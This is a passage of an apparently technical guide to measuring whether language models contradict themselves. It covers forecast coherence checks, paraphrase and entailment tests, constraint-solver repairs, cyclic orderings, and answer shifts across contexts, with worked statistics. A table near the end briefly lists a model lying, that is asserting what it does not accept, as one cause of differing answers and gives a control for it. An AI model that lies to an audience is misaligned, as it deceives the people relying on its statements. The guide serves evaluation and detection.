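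Suppose a model gives 0.7 to P and 0.5 to not-P. The second forecast implies a probability of 0.5 for P, so the trader can profit by moving both prices to a value between 0.7 and 0.5. The same profit is guaranteed whatever happens if the new probability of P is

p = √(0.7 × 0.5) / (√(0.7 × 0.5) + √(0.3 × 0.5)) = 0.592 / 0.979 ≈ 0.60,

which leaves about 0.40 for not-P. If P happens, the trader loses about 0.147 on the first question and gains about 0.190 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains about 0.277 on the first and loses about 0.234 on the second. Either way the profit is about 0.043, which the general formula also gives:

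V = −2 ln(√(F(P)(1 − F(not-P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(not-P))) = −2 ln 0.979 ≈ 0.043.

This measure is stricter near 0 and 1 than a simple sum. Forecasts of 0.5 for P and 0.6 for not-P add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, so both sums are off by 0.1. But under this measure, the violation is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The second is larger because a forecast of 0.01 for not-P implies that P is almost certain, while a forecast of 0.89 for P leaves substantial doubt.

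Forecasts vary slightly between runs, so the probabilities for a claim and its negation will almost never add up to exactly 1. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a check as failed only if their measure of the violation is at least 0.01, which is roughly its value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6.

### How incoherent the models were

Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. They tested some models with written reasoning, some without it, and some both ways. The questions came from prediction markets or were generated from news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. For each check, most models forecast 500 groups of related questions, and the researchers asked each question separately.

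The table shows the violations for o1-mini and the correlation across forecasters between the size of the violations and the Brier score. At the time, o1-mini was among the best reasoning models. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate. In each cell, the first figure is for market questions and the second is for news questions.

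| Check | o1-mini's average violation | Share of o1-mini's checks that failed | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.07 / 0.08 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 0.02 / 0.03 | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Conditional | 0.04 / 0.07 | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.06 / 0.06 | – | 0.62 / 0.49 |

A violation of 0.07 on the negation check is large, since it would take forecasts such as 0.5 for P and 0.75 for not-P to produce it. GPT-4o with written reasoning did somewhat better on a separate set of questions about events before 2028, with an average violation of 0.029 over all ten checks. But it failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones.

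Coherence predicted accuracy moderately well, and the conditional check was the best predictor. The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the highest of 40 that the researchers calculated, using at most 15 forecasters. They also excluded forecasters less accurate than one that always answers 50%. Some of the relationship must reflect general ability, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks.

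### Why coherence does not guarantee accuracy

Even if incoherent forecasts tend to be inaccurate, making them more coherent may not improve them. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o mini's forecast for each question with the adjusted value that a trader would choose, as in the change from 0.7 to 0.60 above. After four rounds of adjustment on the negation check, its average violation fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the violation on the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Adjusting the forecasts with other checks sometimes improved the Brier score slightly, but they found no reliable gain.

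The negation example helps to explain this. The trader's guaranteed profit comes from both questions together. If P happens, lowering the forecast for P from 0.7 to 0.60 makes that forecast worse, even though the gain on not-P is larger than the loss. A researcher who scores only the forecast for P may therefore see no improvement.

A forecaster can also be coherent without knowing anything. One that gives every question a probability of 0.5 passes both the negation and expected-evidence checks. Andrews and Sarkar's example of the opposite extreme is a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150%, a prediction that is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

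### Later results on share prices

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a larger test, with 15 models and 365,100 forecasts. They showed a model a share's daily returns over 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and asked for the probability of each event in a separate session. They then computed the most profitable set of bets against all 14 answers together, so the test could detect incoherence that checks on a few chosen events would miss.

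In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. By betting a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third against the combined event, a trader could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked. These profits aren't comparable with those of Paleka and colleagues, because here the prices stay fixed and the total stake is limited. Measured this way, the violation for the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.1 instead of 0.043.

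The average profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B was not fully coherent, since rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, their rankings on the two measures were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91, which supports the earlier finding with a different kind of question. But some models were trained on data from after the dates in the test, so their accuracy scores may partly reflect memory.

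Incoherence increased when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two shares or several days. The amount of incoherence also depended on the prompt. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but telling it to count the returns itself and adjust the result made them less coherent. Irrelevant details could increase the measured incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to anything it believes. A tester should therefore not treat a violation under one prompt as a fixed trait of the model.

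Testers have to check small groups of related claims because deciding whether a whole set of credences is coherent is an NP-complete problem, as Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. No known method solves such a problem quickly for every large set. Dragonevskiy's experiments, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, also show that a model can pass consistency checks too easily. At 7 billion parameters, there was almost no measurable incoherence, but confidence was near its maximum on most questions. A model that gives a probability of 1 to the claim that the treaty was signed in 1849, and 0 to the claim that it was not, passes the negation check perfectly whether or not it is right, so the tester should also report the model's calibration.

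## Finding contradictions in a set of claims

Checking accepted claims for consistency requires only a yes or no answer to each question, rather than the probability needed to check forecasts. The hard part is knowing what to ask, because a model rarely states a claim and its negation side by side. The tester chooses some propositions, writes several related questions about each, and looks for answers that can't all be right.

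The tester has to keep the context fixed throughout, with the same instructions, role, language and stakes. They ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy an earlier answer, and allow the replies "yes", "no" and "don't know". They also have to repeat each question, because single answers can conflict by chance. If a model answers each of two equivalent questions correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, single answers to the two will conflict in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. Counting an answer only if the model gives it in, say, at least 18 of 20 runs excludes most of these chance conflicts.

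### Writing the questions

Suppose the model has passed a premise test for the claim that the United States and Mexico signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo in 1848. The tester could add the following items.

| Item | Example | Consistent answer | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The treaty's two parties put their signatures to it in 1848 | Yes | The new wording changes the meaning |
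| Negation | The countries did not sign the treaty in 1848 | No | The model misreads "not" |
| Rival claim | The countries signed the treaty in 1849 | No | Both claims could be true |
| Entailment | The countries signed the treaty before 1850 | Yes | The consequence follows only usually |

A supposed paraphrase can easily express a different proposition. "The treaty came into force in February 1848" looks like a rewording of "The countries signed the treaty in February 1848", but Mexico did not ratify it until May, so a model can consistently accept one and reject the other. People should check the paraphrases for this reason. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) had graduate students judge 156 supposed paraphrases mixed with 61 pairs that were not paraphrases. The students agreed with the researchers on 95.5% of the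 supposed paraphrases and 98.3% of the other pairs.

Different answers to a question contradict each other only if the question has just one right answer. If a model is asked to name a neighbour of Greece and answers Albania one time and Bulgaria another, both answers are right. A model also does not contradict itself if it gives a city as someone's birthplace and then gives the country that contains the city.

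Answers to negative questions can be ambiguous. If the tester asks "Did the countries not sign in 1848?", the answer "no" could mean that they didn't sign or that the questioner is wrong. It is safer to present a statement and ask whether it is true or false. The model may still say yes to both a claim and its negation, either because it overlooks the "not" or because it is biased towards "yes". Suppose it does this for 15 of 100 propositions, and says no to both for only one. If it had been answering at random on doubtful questions, the two kinds of conflict should be about equally common. To remove the bias towards "yes", the tester can show both sentences together, in each order, and ask which is true.

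"Don't know" answers need their own category. A model that answers "yes" to a claim and "don't know" to its negation has not contradicted itself. But it has failed to draw a very short inference, which is some evidence that it doesn't treat the claim as settled.

### Early tests of paraphrase and entailment

In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues found that most of the question-answering models they tested gave inconsistent answers. According to Elazar and colleagues, two studies in 2020 found that models that fill in a missing word tend to generate both facts and their negations. Elazar and colleagues tested the same kind of model on paraphrases. For 38 relations, they wrote 328 sentence patterns, such as "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". For a relation with *n* patterns, they reported the share of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in which the model's answers agreed.

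This score falls quickly when answers differ. Nine patterns make 36 pairs. If one answer differs from the rest, eight pairs disagree and the score drops to 78%. A split of five against four lowers it to 44%. The best model, BERT-large, averaged 61.1%, even though it could choose only from plausible answers of the right type. It was correct on 48.1% of the facts with the standard pattern, but on only 29.5% with every pattern.

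In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) also tested entailment. They trained small models, of about 100 million parameters, to answer questions or judge statements. The models answered paraphrased questions consistently 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another. Much of this inconsistency probably came from guessing, since the models answered only 21% and 10% of the questions correctly. When a model answered the original question correctly, consistency rose to 91.8% on the first set and 37.2% on the second.

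The entailment test used pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the model accepted the first statement, it judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. Another test used the contrapositive, which is that if a viper has no brain, it is not a vertebrate. When the model got the second statement of a pair wrong, consistency required it to reject the first, but it did so only 16.5% of the time.

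The same pairs of answers violate both rules, namely those in which the model accepts the first statement and gets the second wrong. The two results differ only in their denominators, so they don't show that the model can reason forwards but not backwards. The model accepted 93.7% of the first statements, all of which were true, and judged 83.7% of the second ones correctly. Per 1,000 pairs, it accepted about 937 first statements and got the second wrong in about 135 of those cases, or 14%. It got about 163 second statements wrong altogether, and the same 135 cases are 83% of those.

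The 85.6% figure is also weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because the model judged 83.7% of the second statements correctly whether or not it had accepted the first. A tester should always compare these two rates. Hase and colleagues also found faulty items, such as "A sunlight is a good health", which nobody could sensibly call true or false, and they thought the model answered "true" too readily.

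### How consistent authors can produce an inconsistent model

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, give an example in which the model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three.

Their explanation is that a model may combine the views of many authors sentence by sentence. Suppose three authors list three cities from north to south. The first writes Warsaw, Berlin, Paris, the second Berlin, Paris, Warsaw, and the third Paris, Warsaw, Berlin. Each order is consistent. But two of the three authors place Warsaw north of Berlin, two place Berlin north of Paris, and two place Paris north of Warsaw. A model that follows the majority on each sentence will assert all three claims, which contradict one another, although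 no author believed all three.

To test this, Betz and Richardson simulated groups of authors, each with consistent beliefs about how to order a set of items. They trained new models only on texts these simulated authors wrote in a simple artificial language. The models' confidence in each sentence roughly matched the share of authors who believed it, and their contradictions were about as frequent and severe as those in the groups' majority views.

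Betz and Richardson then had each model write short texts that drew out the implications of a few sentences it considered true, and trained it further on those texts. This substantially reduced the contradictions, and the models' beliefs gradually stopped changing. So a model can remove some of its own inconsistency without new information about the world. Betz and Richardson leave open whether the same holds for models trained on natural language, which do far more than count authors. Majority voting can't explain the simplest contradictions, in which a model affirms both a claim and its negation, because a majority can't favour both.

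### Choosing which answers to revise

A tester can find a contradiction among a few claims by reading them, and a program called a constraint solver can find one among hundreds. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used a solver in *BeliefBank* to correct a question-answering model's answers. They stored each yes or no answer with the model's confidence in it, and added rules such as "If X is a dog, X has a tail" and "If X is a bird, X is not a fish". They set a penalty for reversing each answer and for breaking each rule. The solver then searched for the combination of answers with the smallest total penalty, a task known as weighted MaxSAT.

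Suppose a model answers yes to these four claims.

| | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and Mexico signed the treaty in 1848 | 0.90 |
| B | California joined the Union in 1850 | 0.95 |
| C | California was already a state when the countries signed | 0.60 |
| D | The countries signed after California joined the Union | 0.55 |

The first rule is that A, B and C can't all be true. The second is that C and D must have the same answer, because they are paraphrases. If the solver must satisfy both rules, it has three reasonable choices: reject A, reject B, or reject both C and D. The table gives the total penalty for each choice under two penalty schemes.

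| Answers to reverse | Sum of confidences | Sum of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| C and D | 1.15 | 0.61 |

If the penalty for reversing an answer is its confidence, the solver rejects A, which is true, because reversing both C and D has a higher total penalty. Yet D's confidence of 0.55 is hardly better than a coin toss. If the penalty is instead the log odds of the confidence *c*, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), it is close to 0 for such an answer, and the solver rejects C and D. That is also the most probable repair if the confidences are independent probabilities, at 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.154, compared with 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.55 ≈ 0.031 for rejecting A.

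Kassner and colleagues used the model's confidences, multiplied by a single factor that they tuned on separate data. In the example, this scaling would not change the choice, but it matters when the solver can also break rules. Their rules had to be breakable because many had exceptions, such as a dog that has lost its tail. They collected 2,612 rules and 12,525 labelled facts about 85 animals and plants, and reported that the solver made the stored answers more consistent and more accurate.

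The second correction was to remind the model of its earlier answers. The model said that swallows have gills, but it said they don't when the question included the statement that swallows are not fish. A tester has to keep the original answers on record, because the solver makes a stored list of answers consistent without changing the model, and the reminder changes the context.

The tester also needs to report the contradiction as well as its repair. Here A, B and C conflict, although any two of them are consistent. This contradiction isn't excusable, as one in a larger set might be, because the model's doubts about the three claims add up to only 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.55, and coherence requires at least 1. The solver's repair drops C, but only a premise test could show that the model doesn't accept C.

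### Circles in dates and places

Consistent answers about dates or positions all fit a single order, so the tester can check them without writing rules by hand. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this to test 12 models in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. For every pair of items in a list, they asked which came first, or which lay further east or north. They asked each question twice, swapping the two items the second time. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs, so this takes 380 questions.

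The researchers treated each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. Arrows that form a circle can't all be right. To measure the inconsistency, they put the items in an order that fitted the answers well, counted the arrows that pointed backwards, and divided by the number of pairs. Because finding the best order is too slow for long lists, they used an approximation that can overstate the inconsistency but not understate it.

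The table gives some of the results as percentages. The first three columns are for lists of 20 dates, which the researchers labelled art, ancient and recent. The last column is for 20 American cities, with east–west comparisons first and north–south comparisons second.

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 1.1 |
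| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 / 25.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 / 75.1 |

GPT-4o's score of 4.2% means that eight of its answers contradicted the order. The very high scores are harder to interpret. A model that always gave the first item listed as the earlier one would have one backward arrow for every pair and score 100%, though its answers would not depend on the dates. Qwen3-235B also did badly on a test that supplied the coordinates of each point on an invented map. It got 63% of the east–west comparisons wrong, while random guessing would get about 50% wrong. This suggests that it misunderstood the question or answer format, so its score probably doesn't measure contradictory beliefs about cities.

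Lin and colleagues also gave the models ten relationships in a family of 11 people and asked for all the others. Only one set of answers was right, so the score was an ordinary error rate, which ranged from 2.0% for o4-mini to 84.3% for the older DeepSeek-V2. Some of the errors were also contradictions. For example, DeepSeek-R1's answers made the same person one relative's great-grandfather and another's grandmother.

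These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well have no trouble with a list of 20 dates. The September 2026 test of share-price forecasts found some incoherence in all 15 models, but it measured probabilities, so it doesn't show how often newer models contradict themselves in answers stated without probabilities.

### Asking whether a claim can be verified and refuted

A yes-or-no question can hide a conflict, because the model has to give one answer even if it would argue equally well for the other. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate prompts to ask whether the model can verify a claim and whether it can refute it.

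| Can verify it? | Can refute it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

"Both" and "neither" distinguish a model that accepts contradictory claims from one that accepts no claim at all. For example, a model that accepts contradictory claims about a treaty's date should be able to both verify and refute that the date is 1849, while a model that accepts nothing about the date should be able to do neither. If asked a single yes-or-no question, either model might answer "yes" half the time.

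"Neither" can also result from an unclear claim rather than a lack of knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492. It had information about Columbus, the Norse explorers and the indigenous peoples, but the claim didn't specify what counts as discovery.

Allen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in May 2025. They used 400 answers to short factual questions from SimpleQA and 400 to graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Half of the answers in each set were correct. They asked each question three times and took the majority response. For comparison, they also had the same models judge the answers with a single question.

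The two-question method took about twice as long and raised macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights performance on true and false answers equally, by an average of 0.062. But the models gave a definite verdict of "true" or "false" on only a little over half of the answers, and the score ignored the rest. The single-question method had to judge nearly all of them. It might have improved as much if it could also have skipped its most doubtful cases, so the comparison does not show that asking two questions makes the judgements better.

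The results depended heavily on the instructions. A short prompt contained only the question of whether the model could verify or refute the answer. A longer one set out steps and, for refutation, included an instruction to build "an affirmative case" against the answer. The figures below are percentages for the science questions.

| Model | Prompt | True | False | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
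| GPT-4o | Short | 36 | 35 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | Long | 11 | 37 | 50 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Short | 39 | 36 | 20 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Long | 22 | 33 | 44 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Short | 44 | 41 | 4 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Long | 25 | 37 | 37 | 1 |

The share of answers that a model labelled as refutable is the sum of its "false" and "both" results. For GPT-4o this rose from 43% to 87%, although half of the answers were correct. A model that can refute nearly everything will produce many "both" results, just as a skilled lawyer can argue either side of a case without accepting both. The claims were the same under both prompts, so most of GPT-4o's "both" results must have come from the instructions. This counts against Allen and colleagues' view that "both" is a sign of real inconsistency that no rewording of the claim could resolve.

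The tester should use short, neutral prompts and run a further test if the model defends both of two contradictory claims. If a model accepts both 1848 and 1849 as dates for the same signing, it should rely on 1848 in some tasks and 1849 in others, even when the context is fixed. If it was only arguing each side, it will probably rely on one date throughout. If it defended neither date, it should look the date up or decline the task. If it relies on a date anyway, it has accepted one that it could not defend.

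Allen and colleagues also built a reasoning program that keeps working when it reaches a contradiction, because it uses a paraconsistent logic, in which contradictory premises don't entail everything. They gave it 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as that no benzodiazepine is addictive. The program inferred 712 more statements and asked GPT-4o about each. It found 92 conflicts, among them the inference that Valium is not addictive, which GPT-4o refuted. These conflicts were between the program's rules and GPT-4o's answers, not within the model, but the same program could store a model's own claims and still reason from them when some contradict each other.

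### Contradictions in long texts

When a model has written a long report, the tester can compare the claims in the report instead of asking new questions. The tester splits the text into claims that stand alone, as described earlier, and gives them in pairs to an inference model. This is a classifier, or a language model instructed for the task, that decides whether the second claim follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

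A text with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of claims. That is 4,950 pairs for 100 claims and 1,999,000 for a book with 2,000 claims. At a tenth of a second per pair, comparing the 100 claims takes about eight minutes, and comparing those in the book takes more than two days.

False alarms are a more serious problem than time. Suppose a 100-claim report contains five contradictory pairs, and the inference model detects 90% of contradictions but also flags 1% of the compatible pairs. It will find four or five real contradictions and raise about 49 false alarms, so about one flagged pair in twelve will be real. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is hard to achieve. In the resampling study by Liu and Cohan, a judge that checked answers for consistency agreed with people on 98% of examples, which was accurate enough for estimating confidence but would produce too many false alarms in a search like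 this one. Checking the flagged pairs with a second judge that has the same error rates would leave about four real contradictions and fewer than one false alarm, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Two language models are likely to misjudge some of the same sentences, so a person should read the pairs that remain.

Comparing only claims about the same subject takes less time and produces fewer false alarms. If the 100 claims fall into ten topics of ten, there are only 450 pairs to compare. But the tester may miss a conflict between a claim about "the treaty" and one about "the peace settlement" if the program doesn't link the two terms to the same subject.

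Comparing claims in pairs cannot find a contradiction that needs three claims. "The countries signed in 1848", "California joined in 1850" and "California joined three years after the signing" contradict each other only when taken together. Checking every group of three would take 161,700 comparisons for 100 claims. It is more practical to extract the dates, quantities and orderings into a table and check them with arithmetic, a constraint solver or a search for circular orderings.

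Some of the remaining conflicts won't be contradictions in what the model accepts. If it writes 1849 in one section and later adds "I gave the wrong year above; it was 1848", it has withdrawn the first claim. In written reasoning, a model often tries out an answer and then drops it. The tester should compare only claims that the model hasn't withdrawn or dropped by the end of the text.

### Consistent answers without acceptance

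A set of answers can be perfectly consistent and mostly wrong. Elazar and colleagues compared the language models with a rule that gave the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject. If most television programmes in the data had aired on one network, the rule named that network for all of them. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate, so they also reported how often a model gave the correct answer with every wording.

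Other measures have similar gaps. Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the model followed, where a rule applies only if the model accepts its condition. A model that answered "no" to every question about animals would never accept that anything was a dog, so it could never break the rule about tails. In the test by Lin and colleagues, a model that put all the events in the reverse of their true order would have no circles and an inconsistency score of 0.

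Errors that a model learned from its training data can also be consistent with each other. For example, a model might give 1849 as the treaty's date and say that California joined the Union a year later. Only comparing its claims with a reliable source will reveal such errors.

A model may also say yes to a claim and no to its negation only because it reverses its answer when the word "not" appears. To check for this, the tester can invent 50 treaties and ask the model about a claim and its negation for each, such as "Peru and Denmark signed the Treaty of Port Almira in 1848" and "Peru and Denmark did not sign the Treaty of Port Almira in 1848". A model that says yes to the first and no to the second has given consistent answers about a treaty that doesn't exist. If it does this for 40 of the 50, the same pattern of answers about a real treaty is poor evidence that it accepts the date.

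## Comparing a model's claims across contexts

A search that keeps the context fixed would miss the contradiction in the treaty example, because the model gave 1848 and 1849 in different conversations. To find such contradictions, the tester puts the same question at the end of two or more contexts and compares the answers. Opposite answers can have at least six causes.

| Cause | Control | What the difference shows |
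|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat each context many times and compare the rates | Nothing about the contexts |
| New evidence | Put the same evidence in both contexts | The model may have had good reason to change its answer |
| A different question | End both contexts with the same self-contained question | The two claims may be compatible |
| An assigned role | Ask again outside the role | The model may have been speaking for a character |
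| A lie | Add a task in the same context that the deceived audience won't see | The model asserted something it doesn't accept |
| Acceptance that varies with context | Run a premise test in each context | The model accepts contradictory propositions |

Only the last cause is a contradiction among the propositions the model accepts. A lie is a conflict between what a model accepts and what it asserts. The other four can lead a model to produce opposite sentences even when the propositions it accepts are consistent.

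### Subtracting the sampling noise

Suppose the tester asks whether p is true in 50 new conversations with context A and 50 with context B. The model asserts p in 46 of the conversations with A and 31 of those with B, and asserts not-p in the rest. The rates are *a* = 0.92 and *b* = 0.62. If the tester picks one answer from each context at random, the probability that they disagree is

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) = 0.92 × 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.08 ≈ 0.40.

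But two answers from the same context can disagree as well. The probability of that is 2*a*(1 − *a*) ≈ 0.15 in A and 2*b*(1 − *b*) ≈ 0.47 in B, or about 0.31 on average. Subtracting the average from 0.40 leaves 0.09, which is the square of the difference between the rates:

*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) − [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] = (*a* − *b*)² = 0.30² = 0.09.

Sampling noise therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the disagreement. The excess is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when the model always gives opposite answers in the two contexts. Because the excess is the square of the difference between the rates, moderate shifts look small, so the tester should report both rates with it. For questions with more than two possible answers, such as dates, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in each answer's rate between contexts.

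With only 50 runs per context, 0.09 is a slight overestimate, because chance differences between the samples also add to the square. Comparing each answer only with the other 49 from its own context corrects for this and gives about 0.084.

A significance test shows whether chance could explain the difference in rates. The model asserted p in 77 of the 100 conversations, so if the context made no difference, the standard error of the difference would be

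√(0.77 × 0.23 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.084.

The observed difference of 0.30 is 3.6 times as large, and chance would produce one at least that big about 4 times in 10,000.

A p-value of 0.0004 is strong evidence of a difference between contexts if the tester chose the proposition in advance, but weaker if it is the most striking of 200. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten of 200 propositions would seem to differ even if the context affected none of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00025, so 0.0004 would fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most rank × 0.05/200, and counts every result up to that rank as a real difference. If 0.0004 came tenth, its limit would be 0.0025 and it would pass. When the tests are independent, this procedure keeps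 the expected share of false alarms among the flagged propositions at or below 5%.

All this assumes that the runs are independent, so the tester should collect each of the 50 answers in a separate conversation. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 paper, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context. Their answer probabilities drifted at first and settled only after enough repetitions.

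Written reasoning adds another source of variation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model from an instance, which is the model together with a particular text in its context. In one experiment, a model reasoned several times about whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and answered several questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers from the same instance generally predicted each other better than answers from different instances did. So a rate of 62% might mean that the model's answer varies within every conversation, or that it consistently asserts p in 62% of them. Keeping each piece of reasoning and resampling only the final answer would distinguish these cases.

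The model can answer significantly differently in two contexts without contradicting itself. If the tester requires the same answer in at least 90% of runs, as in the earlier rule of 18 out of 20, the model meets the standard for p in context A but for neither p nor not-p in context B, where it is unsettled.

### Keeping the question and the evidence the same

Context can change what a question means. "When did the Mexican–American War begin?" likely refers to the outbreak of fighting (April 1846) after a discussion of battles, but to the United States' declaration of war (May 1846) after a discussion of Congress. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by asking a question that stands alone, such as "In which month did Congress declare war on Mexico?", and by having the model restate its claim in full.

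Evidence is harder to hold constant, because almost anything a user says can be evidence. The textbook in the treaty example is a case in point. Suppose the model's credence in 1848 is 0.999, and a textbook would print 1849 with a probability of 0.98 if that were the right year and 0.01 if the right year were 1848. After hearing about the textbook, its credence in 1848 should be

(0.999 × 0.01) / (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.98) ≈ 0.91.

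A model might therefore reasonably hedge, but it should not switch its answer to 1849. To test whether the textbook caused a switch, the tester can mention the textbook in both contexts and vary only the other details.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that some of the information a model receives over a long interaction should change its beliefs and some should not. A tester who counts every change as a failure would give the best score to a model that ignores evidence.

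Two contexts can also contain the same evidence in a different order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models ten short descriptions of evidence and moved one compelling item between four positions. One well-calibrated model's belief depended strongly on whether the item came first or later. The order carried no information in this experiment, so the change in belief was unjustified. A tester should shuffle the evidence between runs, so that an effect of order doesn't look like an effect of the context.

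### Verdicts on everyday disputes

Moral questions are a hard test of these controls, because it is often unclear which details are relevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was. Another model rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. Some versions changed only a trivial detail, such as the weather, while others told the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases.

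| Model | Three runs of the original not all the same | Verdict changed after a trivial edit | Verdict changed after a new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than sampling noise, because 7.5% lies within the range of the first column. The comparison is too generous to the models. The first column counts dilemmas on which any of three runs differed, but the others compare a single new verdict with the most common of the three original ones. If a model wavers between two verdicts, a new run of the unchanged text should differ from the most common verdict only a third to two thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. An average of 8.3%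 in the first column would therefore lead us to expect changes in about 3% to 6% of cases from noise alone. Trivial edits probably have a small real effect in every model except DeepSeek V3. The effect of a new point of view is far too large for noise to explain.

Persuasive remarks sometimes backfired on the narrator. In one dilemma, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models changed their verdict from nobody being at fault to him being at fault. A remark like this is arguably evidence about the narrator's attitude, so the change isn't clearly a mistake.

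The form of the request mattered at least as much as the story. On the original dilemmas, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict, and 22.5% changed when the same instructions moved from the user's message to the system message, where developers put general instructions. When the models received only the story and could reply freely, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones. Part of that figure is measurement error, because another model had to convert the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66.1% of a sample. But the models also found the narrator solely at fault much less often when replying freely (9.2% of cases) than when choosing from a list (38.2%). If a model gives a verdict only when choosing from a list, that is weak evidence that the model accepts it.

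### Beliefs that drift as a conversation grows

The two contexts can also be two points in the same conversation. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. The study avoided questions with known answers because responses to them depend on ability as well as consistency. A model that can solve a problem may give the same answer before and after 20 pages of conversation because it solves the problem correctly both times, even if nothing from its first answer guided the second. A weaker model that guesses both times will seem inconsistent because it can't solve the problem. When a wrong answer changes, it is also hard to tell which of several errors was responsible.

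Tsujimura and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so the test depended only on whether the model's later choices fitted its earlier belief. Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency. Further pretraining on code and mathematics did, but models trained this way also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues infer that consistency of belief and surface consistency are not necessarily directly linked.

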